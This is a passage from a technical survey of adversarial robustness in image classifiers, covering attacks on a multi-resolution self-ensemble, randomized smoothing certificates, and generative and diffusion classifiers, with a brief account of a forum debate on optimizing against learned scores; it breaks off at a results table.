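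The multi-resolution network also appeared robust only when trained at a very low learning rate, although higher rates gave good accuracy on clean images. This apparent robustness may not hold against all attacks, because Zimmer and Karame found that a low learning rate can make a model's loss irregular, which defeats some attacks but not others.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking and thought it unlikely. On one CIFAR-100 model, they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain mean, and accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They would have expected a much larger fall if CrossMax had been masking gradients. This is weak evidence, since both versions used the same subtractions and random inputs, either of which could also mislead the attack.

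### The re-evaluation

The original attack had found planted adversarial examples only 60% of the time, so Zhang and colleagues designed stronger ones for this defence. Their attacks on the released CIFAR-10 model, all with a budget of 8/255, gave these results:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% |
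| Averaging gradients over the model's random choices (EOT) | 27.5% |
| Best of both attacks on each image | 10.9% |

The third row has the largest single drop. Averaging gives a gradient that includes every layer, so the attack on the copy can target them all at once, and the resulting images also fool the original. The last step more than halved the remaining accuracy. Many images that failed to fool the model under one attack must therefore have fooled it under the other, and a better attack might well lower the accuracy again. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%.

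The first version of this work, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), reported accuracy close to zero because of the bug that let changes add up from one round to the next. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found that the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. At that size, an attack can cover the picture with noise. Fort reported the error in December 2024, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it within days and corrected their results.

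Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. He measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stayed within the limit, though he calls the figure preliminary. The version he tested was larger than the released demonstration and used all 54 layers with predictions. Even if the figure holds, it is less than half of the original claim and about half of what adversarial training had achieved.

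Nobody outside the original team has tested the strongest claims, 78% and 51% with light adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release those models. The light training used the one-step attack, which can cause a network to mask its gradients, so testing these models with an adaptive attack is at least as important as it was for the others.

*Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, a master's thesis (Jabary, 2025), tested the self-ensemble further using the developers' own code. Versions trained with added noise, shuffled resolutions and one-step adversarial training kept much more of their accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 than versions trained with none of the three, which lost nearly all of it. The main tests don't show how much the adversarial training contributed, because Jabary switched the three on and off together. Attacks on individual layers were also often more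 effective than attacks on the combined prediction, as would be expected if the combination rule caused masking.

### Why human-looking attacks were not enough

The most persuasive evidence for the defence was that attacks on it looked like pictures, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan let an attack change pixel values by up to 128/255, sixteen times the usual budget, it turned a pear into two apples and a white cloud into a snowy mountain. When they started from a plain grey image, the attack produced recognisable objects of all 100 classes. They proposed that if attacks on a model typically make sense to people, the model will also be robust.

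This inference is weak because the pictures come from attacks that one particular search found. A model is robust only if no change within the budget is harmful, including changes the search didn't try. For most test images, the adaptive attacks later found harmful changes that the search had missed.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments suggest another explanation for the pictures. They also got recognisable images by attacking ordinary ImageNet classifiers and CLIP, which are not robust. They built the change to the image from several resolutions and added noise and small shifts during the search. The self-ensemble contains the same operations, so an attacker's gradient passes through them and probably becomes smoother and more picture-like. Similarly, in 2017 researchers averaged an ordinary classifier's gradients over noisy copies of an image and got maps that people could easily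 interpret, without changing the classifier or making it more robust.

Fort has since argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as model failures, because they also change what people see. At a lecture in 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images within the 8/255 limit. Choosing from a short list of classes, most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model had. This fairly challenges the assumption that changes of this size never matter to people, especially in images of only 32 by 32 pixels. But two chosen images can't show how common the effect is. Adversarially trained models classify more than 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under strong attacks within the same limit, so the original class must usually remain recognisable.

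### Averaging with a proof

Randomized smoothing with a single network is also a self-ensemble, since it takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, and it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g in terms of an ordinary classifier f:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

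Here ε is random noise added independently to every pixel value (elsewhere it stands for the attacker's budget), and σ is the strength of the noise on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Suppose f assigns noisy copies of the image to class A with probability p_A and to the next most common class, B, with probability p_B. The proof gives the distance an attacker must move the image before B could overtake A.

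1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The old and new clouds overlap, so f can't suddenly give different answers everywhere in the new one.
2. Of all the classifiers with the same p_A, the worst has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with class A on the side that the cloud is leaving. For this classifier, only a copy's position along δ matters, and that position follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ.
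3. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. After the move, the probability of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. By the same argument, the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
5. A stays ahead as long as the first of these is larger than the second, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

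With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the version used for certified ensembles.

The proof assumes nothing about f and never uses its gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. Cohen and colleagues also prove that these two probabilities alone can't certify a larger radius. The 2024 self-ensemble also uses noisy copies, but it passes a few of them through the network together and combines the layers with CrossMax, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The entire self-ensemble could take the place of f, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the self-ensemble classifies images under heavy noise.

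Since p_A can't be computed exactly in practice, the method uses a conservative lower bound estimated from a sample, which leaves a small chance, usually set at 0.1%, that a certificate is wrong. The guarantee also applies to the ideal classifier g, while a deployed system uses a limited number of copies. An attacker who stays inside the radius can still push the two leading classes close to a tie, so the system often declines to answer.

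### What an L2 radius covers

A smoothing certificate limits the L2 length of a change, while the usual attack budget limits each pixel value separately. The length grows with the square root of the number of values changed, which is why small changes to every value of a CIFAR-10 image add up to a long distance:

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

The table expresses L2 distances as equal changes to every value and adds some recent certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) tests networks that learn the function on each connection, and the result shown is for the best of three designs. CEAR is the ensemble of five smoothed networks described earlier.

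| L2 distance | Same change to every value | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.14/255 | 80% (KAN-Robust-Bench) |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 51% (CEAR) |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 25% (CEAR) |
| 1.75 | 8.1/255 | 10% (CEAR) |

The first row uses an L2 distance of 8/255, whereas the usual budget of 8/255 applies to each pixel value separately. The L2 limit allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 8 levels out of 255, or every value by about a seventh of a level. A certified accuracy of 80% at this L2 distance therefore can't be compared with a robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 per pixel value.

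The certificate in the last row, for a distance of 1.75, covers every change within the usual per-pixel budget, so CEAR's robust accuracy under that budget is provably at least 10%. Attacks have already reduced the 2024 self-ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.9%, so its robust accuracy is at most that. The tested self-ensemble may therefore be no more robust than CEAR, even though the claim for the combination of three was 72%.

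L2 certificates cover some changes that exceed the per-pixel budget. A radius of 1.0 covers turning one value from black to white, or changing 100 values by 25 levels each. But the gap between the certified radii and the per-pixel budget widens with image size. In a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, a change of 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of about 12. Cohen and colleagues list results only up to a radius of 3.0, where they certified 12% of images. They argue that larger pictures also stay recognisable under stronger noise, which permits larger radii.

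Other methods certify the per-pixel budget directly. CROWN-IBP, for example, calculates limits on what each layer can output under any permitted change, and certifies an image if those limits guarantee that the correct class scores highest. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains such a network for changes of 8/255 per value and also tests a smoothed network at an L2 radius of 0.25. That radius covers a change of only 1.2/255 if every value changes at once. The two certified accuracies therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, even on the same images.

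### The price of a certificate

Large radii need strong noise and many copies. If all n copies get the same class, the largest radius that the method can certify is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

where α is the permitted chance of error. With α = 0.001, this is about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000, so ten times the work extends the limit by less than a fifth. Covering a distance of 1.74 with 10,000 copies needs noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.54, more than half the full range of a pixel value, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. Noise that strong hides much of a small picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced accuracy on clean images from 67% to 44%.

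They used 100,000 copies for each certificate. On a single graphics card, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours. An ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies, and 100 took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

Recent work often uses 10,000 copies, but larger networks offset some of the reduction in computation. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) passes each copy through a diffusion model that removes the noise and then through a classifier. On ImageNet, these have 552 million and 305 million parameters respectively, and a certificate takes about 20,000 forward passes. The method can choose the noise strength for each image, so it does well at both small and large radii, which a single strength can't. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026)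 replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the network, and reports certificates nearly ten times faster.

Even among certified models, the best training method depends on the radius. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the best CIFAR-10 results below a radius of 0.5 come from a 2019 method that combines smoothing with adversarial training. As the radius grows, its accuracy falls faster than that of methods that first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model.

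## Does modelling the data make a classifier robust?

An ensemble's members still learn only to tell the classes apart, and each can do so from a few details of the image. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the grass behind a dog, so an attacker who alters one fragile texture should have less influence on the result.

This isn't enough by itself, because Bayes' rule only compares the classes, and the attacker needs just a small lead for the wrong one. The case for generative classifiers therefore also relies on their ability to refuse an answer. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, consider a picture of a cat that an attacker has altered until the classifier picks "dog". With a perfect model of dog pictures, either the image really is ambiguous or it is much less probable than dog pictures normally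 are. The classifier can therefore reject an image when

$$-\log p(x, \hat y) > m_{\hat y} + \alpha\, s_{\hat y}$$

Here ŷ is the predicted class, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the left-hand side over training images of that class, and α sets how strict the rule is. The argument depends on adversarial examples lying well away from real images of the class the model picks.

### One model for each digit

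Modelling the data worked well on MNIST. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that tries to redraw the image as each digit in turn.

1. For each digit, train a variational autoencoder on images of that digit alone. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code.
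2. To classify an image, set the encoders aside, because an attacker could fool them like any other network. For each digit, try 8,000 random codes and improve the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Score each digit by how closely its best reconstruction matches the image, minus a penalty for an unusual code.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, adding a small constant to each so that an image unlike any digit gets roughly equal probabilities for all ten.

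With G_c for the decoder of digit c and z for the code, the score in step 3 is, up to a constant,

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \Big[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; \text{penalty}(z) \Big]$$

This score changes only gradually as the image changes, which gives a guarantee. Suppose the best reconstruction as the correct digit is a distance r from the image, and the best as any other digit is a distance d. A change of length ε can increase r by at most ε and reduce d by at most ε. Ignoring the penalty, the prediction therefore can't change as long as

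$$\epsilon < \frac{d - r}{2}$$

With the penalty, the guaranteed L2 distance on MNIST averaged 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method. The guarantee assumes that the search in step 2 finds the best code.

The table gives accuracy after the strongest of many attacks on each image. In the last column, the attacker can change any 12 pixels by any amount. Two of the classifiers first round every pixel to black or white.

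| Classifier | No attack | L2, 1.5 | L∞, 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained for L∞ | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Generative | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Generative with rounding | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The generative classifier did far better than adversarial training against the two kinds of change that the adversarially trained network had not seen. Most of its 77% accuracy against L∞ changes seems to come from rounding. Without rounding its accuracy was 8%, and rounding alone raised an ordinary network's accuracy to 64%, so the generative model contributed perhaps 13 points. Rounding also halved the generative classifier's L2 accuracy. No single version was the most robust to all three kinds of change.

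Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the search over codes prevents an attacker from computing gradients, which might favour their model. They therefore estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only the predicted label, and designed an attack that moves the image towards its best reconstruction as a wrong digit. The altered images that fooled the model mostly looked like something between two digits. This evidence is encouraging, and the L2 guarantee supports it, but a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

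### Deep Bayes and its evaluation

Li and colleagues built faster classifiers of the same general kind, which they call deep Bayes. For each class, the encoder proposes ten codes and the classifier averages over them. In one version, which did best in several tests, the score for class y is

$$\log p(x,y) \approx \log \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{p(x \mid z_k)\,p(y \mid z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k \mid x, y)}$$

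The terms measure how well a code reproduces the image, how well it predicts the class, how common it is, and how likely the encoder was to produce it.

Two versions scored below 50% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so most of the tests on photographs used only aeroplanes and frogs. On 1,577 of these images that every model classified correctly before the attack, the best version kept 84% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. To handle all ten classes, the researchers applied the generative model to the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary image network. This kept clean accuracy near 90% and resisted several attacks better than VGG16 alone, but an attacker could still exploit VGG16 to change those features.

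Other results suggest that PGD was too weak for these models. On MNIST, with budgets up to 0.3, the best version kept 31% accuracy against PGD but only 5% against a similar attack that carries momentum from one step to the next. On aeroplanes and frogs, with budgets up to 0.1, accuracy was 66% against PGD and 38% against the momentum attack.

Li and colleagues thought gradient masking unlikely, because adversarial examples transferred from imitation networks did less damage than direct attacks. A weak direct attack can still beat an even weaker transferred one, so this check doesn't rule masking out. Li and colleagues also said they were not claiming robustness to every attack. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke the classifier along with twelve other defences. They chose it partly because researchers had often suggested that generative models are more robust, and partly because its many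 components make it hard to evaluate. They used simple attacks on the components that matter most.

### Why the label hardly counts

The results on digits did not carry over to photographs, and Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, traced part of the problem to the training objective. They used flow models, which transform an image into simple random numbers through reversible steps and so allow an exact calculation of its probability. Training minimises the sum

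$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

A model that ignores the label and gives all ten classes equal probability loses only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on the second term. The first term is about 10,800 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, at about 3.5 bits for each of its 3,072 values. Learning the class perfectly would therefore improve the total by about 0.03%, and a slightly better model of grass or sky could improve it more.

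A flow model trained in this way classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a separate classification term to the loss raised this to 83.2% but made the model fit the images slightly less well.

The same imbalance undermines the rejection of unusual inputs. A model assigns 99.999% probability to the right class out of ten when that class leads each of the others by only about 20 bits of log-likelihood. The total log-likelihood varies between photographs by much more than this. A cat picture paired with the label "dog" therefore doesn't have an unusual total, even when the model assigns a very high probability to "cat".

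Fetaya and colleagues demonstrated this by blending pairs of images from different classes. On MNIST, the blends were much less probable than real digits, and every blend passed the detector in only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more probable than real photographs on average. Every blend passed, although the detector was strict enough to reject 21% of real test images.

An attacker can use these blends as a path between classes. The boundary attack normally starts from a random image and moves towards the original, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. The detector easily catches random images, so the researchers started from a real image of another class and kept only steps that also passed the detector. On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded on every image within an L2 distance of 33/255, or 0.13. On MNIST it never succeeded, even with a limit of 1.5, because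 the path ran through blends that the detector rejected. A gradient attack on both the classifier and the detector worked on only 3% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images, so a tester who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the models were robust.

To find out what made photographs harder, Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it again gave blends a higher probability than real images. The difficulty therefore came from the amount of variation unrelated to the class. Knowing the digit lets a model predict most of the pixels in a plain MNIST image, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't determine where the cat is, how it is sitting or what is behind it.

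### An accurate generative classifier with no robustness

These flow models were mediocre classifiers and gave high probability to meaningless blends, so a better generative model might have been robust. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, by Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), tested one. They trained a single diffusion model on CIFAR-10, with the class label as an extra input. To classify an image, they calculated its probability under each of the ten labels and chose the label that gave the highest.

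The classifier reached 95.04% accuracy on clean images, close to the 95.42% of a standard network. It classified images more accurately than the flow models and also modelled them better, needing 3.11 bits per value instead of 3.53.

The attack needed the gradient of a long calculation. The team computed this gradient directly and checked it against numerical estimates. One forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes, so they tested only 216 images. PGD fooled the model on all of them, with both an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. The small sample matters little, because if the model could resist the attack on even 1.4% of images, a sample of 216 would contain at least one such image about 95% of the time.

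They also repeated the blending test on 500 pairs, and this time the blends were less probable than the real images, as they should be. High probability between the classes therefore can't explain this model's failure. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two other explanations.

The MNIST autoencoders score an image by its squared pixel distance from a reconstruction, which also made the guarantee possible. Pixel distance is a useful measure of similarity for centred white digits on black, but it matches human judgement poorly for photographs, since shifting a picture of a dog slightly to the left can change thousands of pixel values. A model of photographs needs a more complicated measure, and its scores are then not guaranteed to change slowly around each image.

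The other explanation is that an autoencoder for digits has to describe an image with a short code, which leaves little room to encode an attacker's small changes. The diffusion model's internal representation has as many numbers as the image itself. Li and colleagues had found that shorter codes made some of their classifiers more robust to L∞ attacks, which fits this explanation. But diffusion classifiers that score classes by denoising error have since done much better, including some that work directly on pixels, so a short code can't be essential.

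### A nearly perfect model of the data

Fetaya and colleagues proved by construction that even a much more accurate model of the data need not be robust.

Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, are spread around a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.01, with one point in a thousand inside the ball. Nearly all of class B lies much further out, with one point in a million inside the ball. Inside the ball, A is therefore a thousand times more common than B.

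Now take a model that is exactly right about B but spreads A evenly over the ball and the shell. In so many dimensions, almost all of that volume is in the shell:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1.01}\right)^{3072} \approx 5 \times 10^{-14}$$

The model therefore assigns almost no probability to members of A inside the ball and labels everything there B. By the usual measure this error is tiny, averaging less than 0.02 bits per input. But an attacker can take any member of A in the shell and move it inwards by 0.01. Its correct class is still A, but the model now labels it B and assigns it a probability about twenty million times higher than before, so a rule that rejects improbable inputs won't catch it. The attack works on about half of all inputs, because half belong to A.

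### A perfect model of the data

The model in that example was wrong about a tiny region, but a model with no errors can be just as vulnerable. The following example adapts one from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018).

Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise.
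- Each of 3,072 weak features is a random number with mean 0.05y and variance 1.

A single weak feature is almost useless, since it has the right sign only 52% of the time. Together they are better evidence than the strong feature. Applying Bayes' rule to the true densities means predicting +1 whenever

$$\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\; x_{\text{strong}} \;+\; 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i \;>\; 0$$

When y = +1, the sum contributes 15.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The strong feature contributes 2.9 or −2.9. This rule is correct 99.9% of the time, and no classifier can do better on unaltered inputs.

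Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1. Lowering each weak feature by 0.1 changes its mean from 0.05 to −0.05, so their sum contributes −15.4 on average, and the strong feature is far too small to compensate. Accuracy falls to 1.2%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.1 can't turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that the conflict doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. If a classifier makes errors on a share δ of clean inputs, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

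$$\frac{0.95}{1-0.95}\,\delta = 19\,\delta$$

Any classifier that is 99.9% accurate therefore has a robust accuracy of about 2% at most, whether it is generative or not.

Rejecting inputs with low probability doesn't help much either. After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution they have in ordinary members of the wrong class. Only the strong feature disagrees, as it does in 5% of that class's ordinary members. This disagreement lowers the log-probability by only 2.9, while random variation in the weak features gives log-probabilities a standard deviation of about 39. A threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs would therefore catch only about 6% of attacked ones.

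A rule that rejected inputs whose strong and weak features disagree would catch about 95% of the attacks, while rejecting about 5% of clean inputs. To write such a rule, the designer has to know which features an attacker can alter. The densities don't contain this information, because they describe how often inputs occur when nobody is tampering with them.

How far this applies to photographs depends on how reliable their visible features are. If a strong feature is almost never wrong, Bayes' rule gives it enough weight to override the weak ones. In the example, the exact rule would withstand half of the attacks only if the strong feature were wrong no more than about once in 4.7 million inputs. The visible shape of a dog may be that reliable, and people's ability to recognise dogs despite small changes is some evidence that it is. But a trained model would have to learn how reliable the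 shape is from only tens of thousands of pictures. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks that learned to recognise real photographs from adversarial changes alone, which also suggests that photographs contain many useful but fragile features.

Adversarial training exposes the model to the changes an attacker can make. For one type of linear classifier in a similar setting, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature.

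Adversarial training also works for generative classifiers. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10, one for each class. Each learned to give high scores to clean images of its own class and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attack had altered them to raise its score. Under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, at which the score-based classifier got every image wrong, this classifier was 72.27% accurate. An adversarially trained ordinary network was 70.17% accurate at the same budget, but did better on clean images (90.83% compared with 88.12%).

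Modelling each class may have helped a little, but most of the robustness evidently came from training on attacked images. The two-point lead is also uncertain. Yin attacked the generative classifier by trying to raise a wrong class's score but not to lower the correct class's, so a stronger attack might remove the lead.

### Typical faces and high scores

Contributors to an AI safety forum had a closely related disagreement over whether generated faces are a reason for optimism about teaching human values to AI systems. One essay had argued that because face generators almost never leave out a nose, a system that learns values from enough data might not leave out anything important either. A critic objected that if someone asked a face generator for the most face-like thing possible, the result wouldn't look like a face.

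One commenter thought this objection was confused, because the most probable output of a face generator is a normal face. Another replied that generating typical faces and scoring faces are different tasks. Scores used to choose plans have to stay accurate even when searching for the plan with the highest score, which is much harder than modelling typical examples.

A defender of the analogy answered that a diffusion model can combine the two, because a score can steer it while its output stays close to typical data. The sceptic agreed that this works for faces, which are common in the training data, but expected it to fail when the best plans are unlike anything in its training data. The sceptic predicted that a model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor faces however carefully it was steered.

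The results on classifiers support the distinction between modelling and scoring. The score-based classifier modelled photographs well, but a search quickly found inputs on which its scores favoured the wrong class. Designers can keep a search close to typical data only in their own systems, since an attacker has no reason to cooperate. Another participant doubted that a safe AI system needs scores that withstand every possible adversary, and experiments on small photographs can't settle that question.

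### Shortcuts are a different problem

Generative classifiers do have an advantage when the data change naturally. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares them with ordinary classifiers on five standard tests in which a misleading clue is common in the training data. Few of the men in one collection of portraits are blond, for example, so an ordinary classifier learns to use a person's sex to predict hair colour. The researchers used diffusion models for images and a language model for text, and trained all the models from scratch.

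The table gives accuracy on the group for which the clue is most misleading or, for the tissue slides, on images from a new hospital. The third column gives the best result from three existing remedies for shortcuts.

| Test | Ordinary | Best remedy | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 32% | 33% | 79% |
| Hair colour | 51% | 69% | 69% |
| Tissue slides | 78% | 78% | 91% |
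| Satellite images | 28% | 32% | 36% |
| Toxic comments | 53% | 58% | 61% |

The generative classifier did best on all five, though only narrowly on hair colour. On the comments, its accuracy on data like the training set was 80%, compared with 91% for ordinary training.

The researchers argue that once an ordinary classifier fits most examples using the clue, its loss on them is close to zero, so further training teaches it little else. A generative classifier must still learn to predict the rest of the input. In the comments test, the ordinary model's gradients on the majority of examples soon vanished, while the generative model's did not. Adding text prediction to an ordinary classifier's training did not help, so the benefit came from using the generative model to classify.

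Another experiment compared two simple linear classifiers, one generative and one discriminative, on synthetic data with one reliable feature, one misleading feature and many noisy ones. The generative classifier gave the misleading feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while the discriminative one relied on it until it was trained on thousands. When the reliable feature was made noisier, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one. Generative classifiers seem to give the most weight to whichever features predict the label most consistently.

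This preference helps with shortcuts but not necessarily with attacks. A background or a person's sex is an unreliable clue, but an attacker can't change it by adjusting each pixel value by 8/255. The weak features in the earlier example are extremely reliable when taken together, yet an attacker can change them easily. A classifier that weights features by how consistently they predict the label will therefore rely on the weak features rather than the background.

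The advantage doesn't extend to every natural change either. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their score-based classifier on CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise, altered contrast and other common corruptions. It classified 76.2% correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Without the noisy images, it classified 75.7% correctly and the ordinary network 80.2%, so its small lead came entirely from noise, which diffusion models learn to remove.

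## Why do diffusion classifiers resist attacks that defeat other generative classifiers?

The score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues modelled CIFAR-10 photographs well, but PGD still fooled it on every image. Diffusion classifiers use the same kind of model and also pick the class under which the image is most likely, but they estimate that likelihood by adding noise to the image many times and measuring how well the model removes it under each label. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reported that such a classifier kept 36% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and 76% with an added step that alters the image first, compared with 71% for the best adversarially trained model in their comparison.

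### Scoring a class by its denoising errors

The basic procedure, which Li and colleagues also used in their experiments on shortcuts, has four steps:

1. Mix the image with random noise of a chosen strength, exactly as in training.
2. Give the model the noisy image and the label "cat", let it predict the noise, and record the squared difference from the noise actually added.
3. Repeat this at many noise strengths and take a weighted average of the errors.
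4. Do the same for every other label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

The differences between labels are small. The invented figures below are squared errors per pixel value for a picture of a cat.

| Noise | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.412 | 0.412 |
| Medium | 0.131 | 0.134 |
| Strong | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Average | 0.1880 | 0.1893 |

When the noise is weak, the animal is still visible and the label hardly helps the model. The average errors differ by only 0.0013, but over 3,072 pixel values the difference adds up to about 4.1. If the errors measure log-probability, the picture is about 60 times more likely under "cat".

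They measure it only approximately. A diffusion model generates an image through a chain of ever less noisy versions, so the probability of an image x is a sum over all the chains that could end in it. Write q for the process that adds noise to x, and x₁ to x_T for the noisy versions. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log p(x\mid y) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(x, x_1,\dots,x_T \mid y)}{q(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p(x,x_1,\dots,x_T\mid y)}{q(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid x)}\right]$$

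The right-hand side splits into one term for each link in the chain. Each term compares two bell curves of equal width, one centred on the model's guess at the slightly cleaner image and the other on the correct answer. The comparison depends only on the distance between the centres, which is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. With ẑ for the prediction and z for the true noise, the bound becomes

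$$\log p(x \mid y) \;\ge\; -L_y + C, \qquad L_y = \mathbb{E}_{t,z}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\hat z_\theta(x_t,t,y) - z\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The weights w_t follow from the derivation, and C is a small constant. The classifier puts the bound in place of the true log-probability in Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-L_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-L_{y'}}}$$

Using the bound in place of the true log-likelihood gives exact class probabilities if the gap between the two is the same for every class, because the gaps then cancel. If the gaps differ by more than the winning class's lead, the classifier can choose the wrong label even when the model's true likelihoods rank the classes correctly.

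### A perfect model that has seen the test images

Chen and colleagues wanted to know what limited the plain classifier to 35.94%, so they worked out the best possible diffusion model for a fixed set of images. It needs no neural network. For an image x, its score for class y is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z,t}\left[\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\Big\|\sum_{i \in y} s_i\,(x - x_i)\Big\|_2^2\right]$$

where the x_i are the stored images of that class, s_i is the probability that the noisy copy came from x_i, and α_t and σ_t set the mixture of image and noise. The classifier therefore compares the input with a weighted average of the stored images of each class. AutoAttack never fooled it, and Chen and colleagues took its 100% robust accuracy as support for the idea that accurate modelling makes a classifier robust.

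The "optimal" model's robustness is weak evidence, because its stored images include the test images. An attacked test image lies at most an L2 distance of 1.74 from its original, which the model has stored with the correct label. If every image of another class is more than twice that distance from the original, the attacked image is still closer to its original than to any of them. Searching a list of the labelled test images for the nearest match would be just as robust, without modelling anything. To classify a new photograph, the model would have to rely on pixel distances to the stored images, which are a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

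### Moving the image before classifying it

The trained model's denoising errors on attacked images were much larger than those of the optimal model. Chen and colleagues concluded that attacks push images to places where the trained model is inaccurate, or where its bound is loose, and added a step to move them back. This step, likelihood maximisation, looks for a nearby image that the model can denoise well:

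$$\min_{\hat x}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,z}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\hat z_\theta(\hat x_t,t) - z\big\|_2^2\Big] \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|\hat x - x\|_\infty \le \frac{8}{255}$$

The search runs the model without a label because the correct one is unknown. It takes five gradient steps with momentum, each using one randomly chosen noise strength. This resembles PGD with the opposite aim. The search may change each pixel value by as much as the attacker did. With a smaller limit, it could not undo the attack, and with a larger one, it sometimes turned the image into one of another class.

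Chen and colleagues combine this step with a diffusion classifier to make the robust diffusion classifier (RDC). The table gives their results for 512 CIFAR-10 test images. JEM is an earlier generative classifier that treats an ordinary network's scores as unnormalised log-probabilities. The last column shows results under an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

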